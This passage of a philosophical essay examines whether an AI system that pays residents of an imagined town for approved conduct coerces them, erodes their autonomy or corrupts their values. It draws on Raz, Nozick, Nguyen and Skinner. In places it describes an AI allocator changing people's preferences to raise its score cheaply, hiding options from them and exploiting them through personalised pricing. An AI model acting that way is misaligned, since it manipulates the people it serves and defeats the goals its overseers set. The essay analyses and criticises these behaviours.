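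Letting each person choose their own measure would suit people better than applying one set of weights to a whole town. A retired teacher might ask the allocator to judge her year by how often she saw her grandchildren. But people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. If people can change their measure whenever they like, the AI can influence the change, and if they can't, they are held to a choice they may no longer want. People may also adopt a simple measure as their own standard without any persuasion, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

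Edelman and colleagues hope to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift and manipulation. Their approach is to record people's reasons as well as their choices. In the interview, Edelman said an AI could help people think by pointing out cases that their current values don't handle well, such as when complete honesty would be tactless. The host replied that he understood the idea but was unsure how anyone would put it into practice.

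Another approach is to cap how much an AI may change people, whatever the reason. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both each shift in a person's preferences and the total shift over a period, measured against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. If the allocator could lower the widow's wishes by at most one evening, persuasion would raise her rating only to 6, and the supper club would score more points. Persuasion would still earn far more points per pound, so the cap works only if the town also stops rewarding the cheapest points. The town would also have to estimate how her wishes would have changed without the allocator, which nobody can observe. The cap would also restrict an AI that was helping someone overcome a fear.

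Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that allows good influence without anyone having to define it. The AI may act only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that no alternative beats by every version's standard. Persuading the widow makes no difference by either standard, so it passes the first test, but the supper club beats it on both. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. A council that followed this rule would pay for taxis and supper clubs, but it would often have to leave people's wishes alone, even where a good friend might try to change them.

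## Does being paid to be good make people less free?

Even if an AI allocator didn't change what people want, it would still have power over them, because it would decide part of their income. Denise, for example, drove a delivery van until machines took over the work. She lives in the imagined town on £1,500 a month. The council pays some of this as a basic income, whatever she does. The allocator pays the rest for conduct the council approves of, such as giving people lifts to hospital, visiting lonely neighbours and taking first-aid courses.

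The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires a person acts on are independent and really her own. If Denise can't afford to turn down a visit, she has lost some freedom. If she comes to want only what earns points, she may have lost autonomy, even though nobody is stopping her from doing anything else.

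The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined autonomy in a way that covers both kinds of loss. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* sets out Raz's three conditions for autonomy: the capacity to choose, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person.

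Raz explained adequate options with two imaginary people. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can make only trivial decisions, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive. Nobody is coercing them, but neither has adequate options. Wall adds in *Autonomy and Options* that autonomy belongs to a whole life or a long stretch of one. On that view, one month of unwanted visits would do little harm to Denise's autonomy, but ten years of them might do more.

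### When she can't afford to refuse

The simplest argument against the scheme is about pressure:

1. Denise needs some of the allocator's money for rent, food and heating.
2. She gets it only if she does what the council approves of.
3. Someone who would lose her home by refusing has no reasonable choice but to accept.
4. To make someone act by leaving her no reasonable choice is to coerce her.

Most of the dispute is about the last step, because the council is offering Denise money, and people usually think that threats coerce and offers don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* traces the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In his account, one party coerces another if it tries to stop her from doing something by credibly telling her that it will make doing so less attractive, and she holds back partly for that reason. The allocator seems to fit, because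 its offer is meant to stop Denise from spending Tuesday at home, and she will be £20 poorer if she does. But a shop that won't hand over a coat without payment fits too, since anyone can reword an offer as a threat.

Philosophers therefore compare the proposal with a *baseline*, the situation the person would normally be in. They take the outcome she likes less and ask whether it is worse than the baseline. Someone who refuses a robber ends up worse off than normal, but someone who turns down a package holiday doesn't. For Denise, the outcome she likes less is living on the basic income alone, and there are at least three baselines to compare it with:

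- What usually happens. She has been getting £1,500 a month, so losing part of it makes her worse off, and the proposal is a threat.
- What would happen without the scheme. If the council would then pay only the basic income, the proposal is an offer.
- What she is owed. If residents have a right to an equal share of the wealth that machines produce, keeping back some of hers until she volunteers is a threat. If they have no such right, it is an offer.

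Nozick showed why what usually happens is a poor guide to whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. A slave owner who beats a slave every day says he will skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. This would be better for the slave than a usual day, but it is plainly a threat, because nobody should be beaten at all. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard work, compares the proposal with what the person is owed. He adds that a threat coerces only if it leaves the person no reasonable alternative. On his view, relabelling a deduction as a bonus makes no difference, because it doesn't change what residents are owed.

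The best reply to the argument is that the allocator gives Denise a new option. She would be poorer without the allocator, and she can still say no. Many people can't afford to leave their jobs, but few of them would say their wages coerce them.

In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman argues that an offer of pay can be coercive. He imagines an employer on an island who offers a destitute person work for barely enough to live on. If the employer has also stopped her from building a boat to leave, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because she would be better off if he had left her alone. A critic can reply that the ban on boats coerces her and the offer merely exploits it. Either way, a council should avoid acting like the employer, as it would if it banned residents from charging each other for lifts so that only the AI system could pay for them.

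Joan McGregor doesn't think it matters who caused the dependence. In her account, coercion requires that the weaker party depends on the stronger party, that the stronger party can influence whether something very bad happens to the weaker one, and that the stronger party takes advantage of this. A council that used Denise's rent to get her to make visits would meet all three conditions, even if it had nothing to do with her losing her job.

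A practical test is whether Denise could easily refuse if she wanted to. This test comes from the ethicist Saghai and is used in *Ethical implications of economic compensation for voluntary medical male circumcision*, which discusses payments meant to reduce the spread of HIV. The paper warns that a month's wage might be too much for a poor man to weigh freely. For Denise, the answer depends on how much of her income comes without conditions. Suppose her essentials cost £1,050 a month and she has £2,100 in savings.

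| Unconditional share of £1,500 | Basic income | Left after essentials if she refuses everything | How long her savings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | −£1,050 | 2 months |
| 30% | £450 | −£600 | 3½ months |
| 50% | £750 | −£300 | 7 months |
| 70% | £1,050 | £0 | She doesn't need them |
| 90% | £1,350 | £300 | She doesn't need them |

She can refuse everything indefinitely once the unconditional share reaches 70%. Below that, she can still refuse some tasks if the allocator pays for each act separately. At 50%, she needs £300 of the £750 on offer, so she can turn down three-fifths of the work. If the allocator instead pays the whole £750 only to people whose score stays above a threshold, a single refusal could cost her all of it.

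The 70% is also specific to Denise. A neighbour with a disabled son and essentials of £1,350 would need 90%, and Denise herself would need about 77% if her rent rose by £100. A council that wants people to be able to refuse should therefore base the basic income on the cost of their essentials, not on a fixed share of their income.

The unconditional basic income also has to be secure. Some people fear that governments will stop supporting citizens whose work is no longer worth much. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) argue that such support can last, because nearly every rich country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people. But the basic income would protect nobody if the council could cut it for people who refused too often.

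Even at 90%, Denise might find the money hard to resist. On Joel Feinberg's account, coercion depends on how much pressure a person feels, so some very tempting offers would count as coercive. Most philosophers don't go that far, because people have also done harmful things for fame or love, and few would excuse them for being sorely tempted. Research ethics committees worry that large payments stop people from thinking about risks. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* treats this as mostly a question of fact and reports that the fear seems exaggerated. The worry is strongest when the act is dangerous or the person dislikes doing it, which is seldom true of driving a neighbour to hospital.

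### Living by the score

Suppose Denise can easily afford to refuse. The scheme might still change what she thinks a good neighbour is. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends of a relative who went on a long holiday in Europe and wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. In value capture, a person's surroundings give her a simplified version of her values, and the simple version takes over her decisions. He returned to the subject in a book, *The Score* (2026). The argument applied to Denise is:

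1. She began with a rich idea of neighbourliness that she had never fully put into words.
2. The allocator shows her a number that stands for it.
3. She comes to use that number, unchanged, to decide what to do and to judge how well she has done.
4. Someone who runs part of her life by another party's standard is less the author of it.

Payment alone doesn't make the third premise true, because people can respond to an incentive without adopting its measure as their own. Nguyen illustrates the difference with American law schools, which the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank. Schools that had served poor local communities changed course because a fall in the ranking meant fewer donations and applicants, but many prospective students came to care about the ranking itself and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education. If Denise makes the visits on the allocator's list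 because she needs £300, she is responding to an incentive, as the schools did. She is like the students only if the points become her own measure of a good month.

Capture can also be partial. Denise might still say that kindness is what counts, but use her points to judge whether she has been kind. Suppose the man next door talks for an hour about his dead wife, and the AI gives the visit 4 points because no shopping got done. If Denise concludes that it was a poor visit, the score now determines how she applies her values, even though she would describe them the same way as before.

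There is fairly good evidence that people can adopt a score as their own standard. Nguyen relies on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who read online discussions between law school applicants. Governments also became intent on rising in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, although no reward depended on it. But nobody has measured how often this happens with civic scores. In Meritown, residents constantly challenged what the scores meant, and most people in City Z didn't understand theirs or know they had one.

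The best reply challenges the fourth premise by pointing out that people buy step counters because they want the numbers to motivate them, and that everybody gets their values from somewhere. Nguyen grants both points. He once tried to show that value capture violates autonomy, but gave up that version of the argument after reading feminist philosophers who stress how much even independent people owe to others. He now says he is undecided.

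Nguyen's main objection is that values borrowed from an institution suit individuals badly. An institution needs a measure it can count and compare across thousands of people, but no one person needs that. People normally adjust their aims as they find out what suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable while he tried to climb ever harder routes, and happy once he looked for elegant ones. Money could interfere with this kind of learning. If Denise's first-aid course bores her, that is a sign that she should try something else, but she may ignore it to earn £80.

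An AI allocator could partly answer the complaint about fit by giving each resident a different measure. Denise might earn points for long conversations, and a shy neighbour for repairing bicycles. Residents could still object that someone else chose their measure. This matters more with an allocator than with a friend who gives good advice, because the allocator also has to protect a budget, and the values that suit Denise may not be the ones that cost it least.

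Nguyen doesn't object to using a measure as a tool, so long as a person sometimes asks whether it still serves what she cares about. Denise would find that easier in a town that paid for each act and kept no running total, because she would have no number meant to measure how good she was.

### Credit for a paid kindness

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He is honest because honesty is good for business. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his conduct has no moral worth because he doesn't do it out of duty.

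According to the argument, an act earns moral credit only if the person does it because it is right. If Denise gives lifts for the £20, her lifts earn no credit, however much good they do. The town will have many more good deeds if the allocator pays for most kinds of help, but perhaps fewer that anyone deserves praise for.

Kant's own standard is too strict to count against payment in particular. He also denied moral worth to helping people because you enjoy making them happy, so many of Denise's unpaid lifts would have had no moral worth either. A more plausible premise is that acting out of concern for someone deserves credit, and acting for money deserves less.

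There are two good replies to this weaker version. First, the passenger gets to hospital either way, and that matters more than how much praise his driver deserves. Second, people can act from more than one motive. A nurse who takes a salary may also care deeply about her patients, and few people would say that being paid makes her less kind.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine a man with a mechanism in his brain that would force him to decide rightly if he were about to decide wrongly. He decides rightly on his own, so the mechanism never acts. They think he deserves full credit, because credit depends on what actually led to his decision. The £20 could work the same way when a driver has mixed motives. If Denise's concern for her neighbour was enough to get her into the car, the money was only a backup, and she deserves as much credit as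 an unpaid driver.

The difference is that she knows about the money, so, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, neither she nor her passenger can be sure why she came. This makes her less free in one respect, because she can no longer give a lift that is plainly a gift. The council could restore that option by letting drivers turn the payment down. If the unconditional share is low, though, only residents with other income could afford to refuse the payment and so show others that they were being generous.

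### One ranking of good deeds

The political scientist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, like coercion and persuasion, because all three are ways some people get others to do what they want. *Strings Attached*, a Times Higher Education review of her book, presents this as her answer to the defence that incentives are harmless because they are simply trades, as someone might say of the one between the council and Denise.

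If an incentive is a use of power and not just a trade, we have to ask more than whether both sides agreed to it. Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, proposes three tests: whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and what the incentive does to the character of the people involved. According to the Cato Institute's review of her book, she applies them to plea bargaining, payments to medical research participants, International Monetary Fund loan conditions, and rewards for children who learn.

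Paying for hospital lifts easily passes the test of purpose. Paying residents to be good in general is harder to defend, for these reasons:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what a good life contains and which duties come first.
2. The allocator has to put a price on each kind of conduct, so it ranks them.
3. When much of people's income depends on that ranking, those who disagree with it lose money.
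4. A public authority shouldn't make people pay for a reasonable disagreement.

Suppose Denise thinks the most useful thing she can do is organise tenants against a bad landlord. If she spends ten hours a week on that instead of giving lifts, which pay £10 an hour, she loses £100 a week. Someone who agrees with the council's list can follow her conscience without losing money. John Stuart Mill saw this danger long before AI, and thought that shutting people out of earning a living because of their opinions silenced them about as well as prison would.

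In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel raises a different objection, that money can corrupt the norms of a practice people used to run without it. Once the council pays for visits to a lonely man, people may start to see them as a service it buys for him. But the argument needs evidence for each practice, since money probably spoils friendship more easily than vaccination. Brown (2015), in *Social values and the corruption argument against financial incentives for healthy behaviour*, finds that the argument has limited force against health payments without more evidence and better reasons.

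The main reply to the argument from authority is that no government is neutral. A council that funds a swimming pool instead of an opera house has also ranked two ways of living, and voters can remove councillors whose ranking they dislike. Raz himself believed that governments may encourage worthwhile ways of life if they don't coerce people and many different ways remain open. So the argument can't rule out every reward for good conduct. It is strongest when the list of rewarded acts is long, the rewards make up a large share of people's income, and the council scores people as a whole. It is weaker against a fixed payment for driving patients to hospital, because people need to agree on little more than that patients should get there.

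### Walden Two

The psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community run by reward in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Its members, about a thousand people, get goods and services free, and each adult owes about four labour credits a day in return. Managers set the credits for each job and adjust them to demand, much as the town's AI adjusts its rates. An hour of cleaning sewers earns about 1.5 credits and an hour in the flower gardens earns 0.1, so earning four credits takes about two hours and 40 minutes in the sewers or 40 hours in the gardens.

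Members of Walden Two do light work and may leave. The main problem is that the community's designers shape people's wishes from infancy, so they need little pressure. Psychologists train the children to tolerate frustration and not to envy one another. As adults they follow the community's code closely and feel free, because it requires only what they already want to do. Frazier, the founder, sees this as the great strength of reward over punishment, since nobody rebels against their own wishes.

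Raz's definition of autonomy requires more than feeling free. Wall points out that someone could have all the mental capacities that autonomy requires and still be controlled by a manipulator who steers how she uses them. Frazier's answer is that parents, advertisers and priests already shape everyone's wishes, so it would be better if someone did it competently. This is partly right, but in an ordinary town those influences conflict, and people can play one off against another.

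Walden Two removes that protection. Its planners are not elected, and a member who dislikes a rule may complain to the managers and then to the planners, but may not argue about it with other members. Denise's council could copy the labour credits without either arrangement. If residents can vote on the price list and complain about it to each other, they at least have a chance to notice when it starts to shape them.

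### The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

In 2012 Persson and Savulescu described an imaginary computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes his mind so quickly that he doesn't notice. It doesn't prevent lesser wrongs, such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse. They consider the freedom to torture a child worth almost nothing compared with the harm to the child.

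The bioethicist John Harris (2010) finds the machine horrific. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made people able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that people who can't choose to do wrong aren't choosing to do right either, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He doesn't object to laws, education or anything else that gives people reasons to behave well, so long as they can still behave badly.

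Philosophers disagree about what the freedom to do wrong is worth. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris often inconsistent about why it matters. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people pursue good things with it, so on his view people lose nothing of value when they lose the chance to murder. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls that too strong, and Wall thinks some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respect.

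If Denise's basic income covers her essentials, she is still free to behave badly. She can spend the week insulting her neighbours and lose only the top-up. The payments give her a reason to behave well, which is the kind of influence Harris accepts. His defence of the freedom to do wrong is therefore an objection to the scheme only if refusing would ruin her.

The case for the God Machine does little to support the council either. The machine completely blocks a few terrible acts and leaves the rest of life alone. The allocator attaches payments to much of ordinary life without blocking any of it, and most of what it doesn't pay for is harmless. Denise, for example, does no wrong by staying at home with a novel. Persson and Savulescu can point to the victims their machine would save, but a council that wants to put heavy pressure on people through their incomes has no comparable harm to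 prevent.

The two sides also disagree about losses that people never notice. Persson and Savulescu argue that a man who chooses to stay in a room stays freely, even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that someone whose passport the authorities have secretly cancelled has lost the freedom to travel, even if he never tries to. An AI allocator could easily restrict people in a similar way. If it predicted that Denise would turn down well-paid night lifts, it might stop showing them to her. She wouldn't feel constrained when choosing from the remaining tasks, but on Harris's view she would be less free.

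Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will. The God Machine would make people unfree in this way even if they never planned a crime. A council that could rewrite its price list overnight would make Denise unfree in the same way, even if it never changed the list.

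As a partial safeguard, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine blocks. Some kinds of act would be permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed, whatever the assembly wanted. The council could similarly protect some acts by listing things that may never affect anyone's payments, such as voting, worship, joining a union and complaining about the council. Meritown had no such list, and residents there lost points for petitioning.

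### Wages, taxes and conditional cash transfers

People already live with many payments that depend on their conduct, and most of them don't feel oppressed. Employers pay for work, and governments tax cigarettes and give tax relief for donations to charity. Since 1997 Mexico, and later Brazil and many other countries, have run *conditional cash transfers*, which give poor families money if, for example, their children go to school and attend health checks. An AI allocator would differ from these in degree, on four points:

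| | What it covers | Does the rate depend on the person? | Can people read the rule? | How can they get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Hours at work | Partly, through bargaining | Usually, in a contract | Find another employer |
| Cigarette tax | One product | No | Yes | Stop smoking |
| Conditional cash transfer | A few acts | By family size and income | Yes | Give up the money |
| Denise's allocator | Anything the council approves of | It can | Not necessarily | Give up the money or move away |

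The range of behaviour an AI system pays for matters because people can usually get away from other things they dislike. A full-time job takes up about 35 of the 112 hours a week that someone is awake, while a system that pays for patience, exercise and kindness can affect how they behave during all of them.

Paying each person a different rate can also exploit people. Suppose the council pays everyone £20 for a hospital lift, and Denise would accept as little as £12. She gains £8 a lift. With an unconditional share of 50%, she needs 15 lifts a month to cover the missing £300. If the AI learns her lowest price and pays her £12, she needs 25. She agrees to every lift, yet nearly all the benefit goes to the council, which is what philosophers usually mean by exploitation. People who badly need money tend to accept less, so a system that paid everyone their lowest price would pay the poorest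 residents least. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* describes how companies already build profiles of people to target them with online advertising, and an allocator would have better data than most advertisers.

If Denise can't find out why her rate fell, she can't dispute it or plan around it. Payment rules don't have to be this opaque, since DeepMind's researchers found a rule for sharing coins that did nearly as well as their neural network and could be stated in a sentence or two. A flat, published rate would end both the secrecy and the personal pricing, though the council would have to give up some of the savings that made AI attractive.

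A worker with a bad boss can look for another one, but a town has only one council. Several allocators with different lists would help with this lack of choice and with the argument from authority. Denise could then choose one that pays for organising tenants, though she would need to be able to switch without losing a month's money.

Conditional cash transfers are the closest comparison. In Malawi, Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler offered cash to the families of adolescent girls, in some places only if the girls attended school. Their results, published in 2011, showed that the condition kept more girls in school. But teenage marriage and pregnancy were less common among girls whose money came without conditions, mainly because those who dropped out still received it. A condition can thus encourage the behaviour a government wants while withholding money from the people who most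 need it. Denise would be in the same position if she fell ill and couldn't drive.

### Commitments she chooses

So far the council has decided what Denise should do. But payments could add to her autonomy if they helped her do something she had already decided to do. *Financial incentives to motivate treatment for hepatitis C with direct acting antivirals*, the plan for an Australian trial, points out that people don't always act as they would like to, and that money can help them act on their own preferences.

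Suppose Denise wants to visit her late mother's best friend every Sunday but keeps putting it off. She asks the allocator to hold back £40 of her basic income each month and release £10 after each visit. She chose the goal and the amount, and can cancel with a month's notice. Wall regards binding commitments, such as marriage, as one of the main ways people live on their own terms. But he adds that a commitment has to leave someone with enough options afterwards, so an autonomous person can't sign away the rest of her life.

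This is also a reason for a generous basic income. With a 90% share, Denise has £300 to spare and can safely put £40 of it at risk. If the share were 50%, one missed Sunday could leave her without enough money for food, so her promise to herself would start to work like a threat.

Payment can also free people who are short of money. Suppose a woman cares for her sick sister by day and cleans offices at night to pay the rent. If the allocator pays her £300 a month for the care, she can give up some of the night shifts, sleep properly and perhaps take a course. The same £300 without conditions would give her as much freedom, and it would continue if her sister moved to a hospice. The condition makes sense only if it achieves something else, such as persuading taxpayers to fund care they wouldn't otherwise pay for, or getting help to someone who would have gone without.

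That person's freedom counts too. A man who can't drive and has no one to take him anywhere is a little like Raz's man in the pit. A lift to hospital or to a friend's house gives him options he values and can't provide for himself. If too few residents offer lifts at £20, the council could raise the rate to £25 or cut the basic income until people needed the work. Either would probably get him more lifts, and the cut would be cheaper, but only the higher rate would leave drivers free to refuse.
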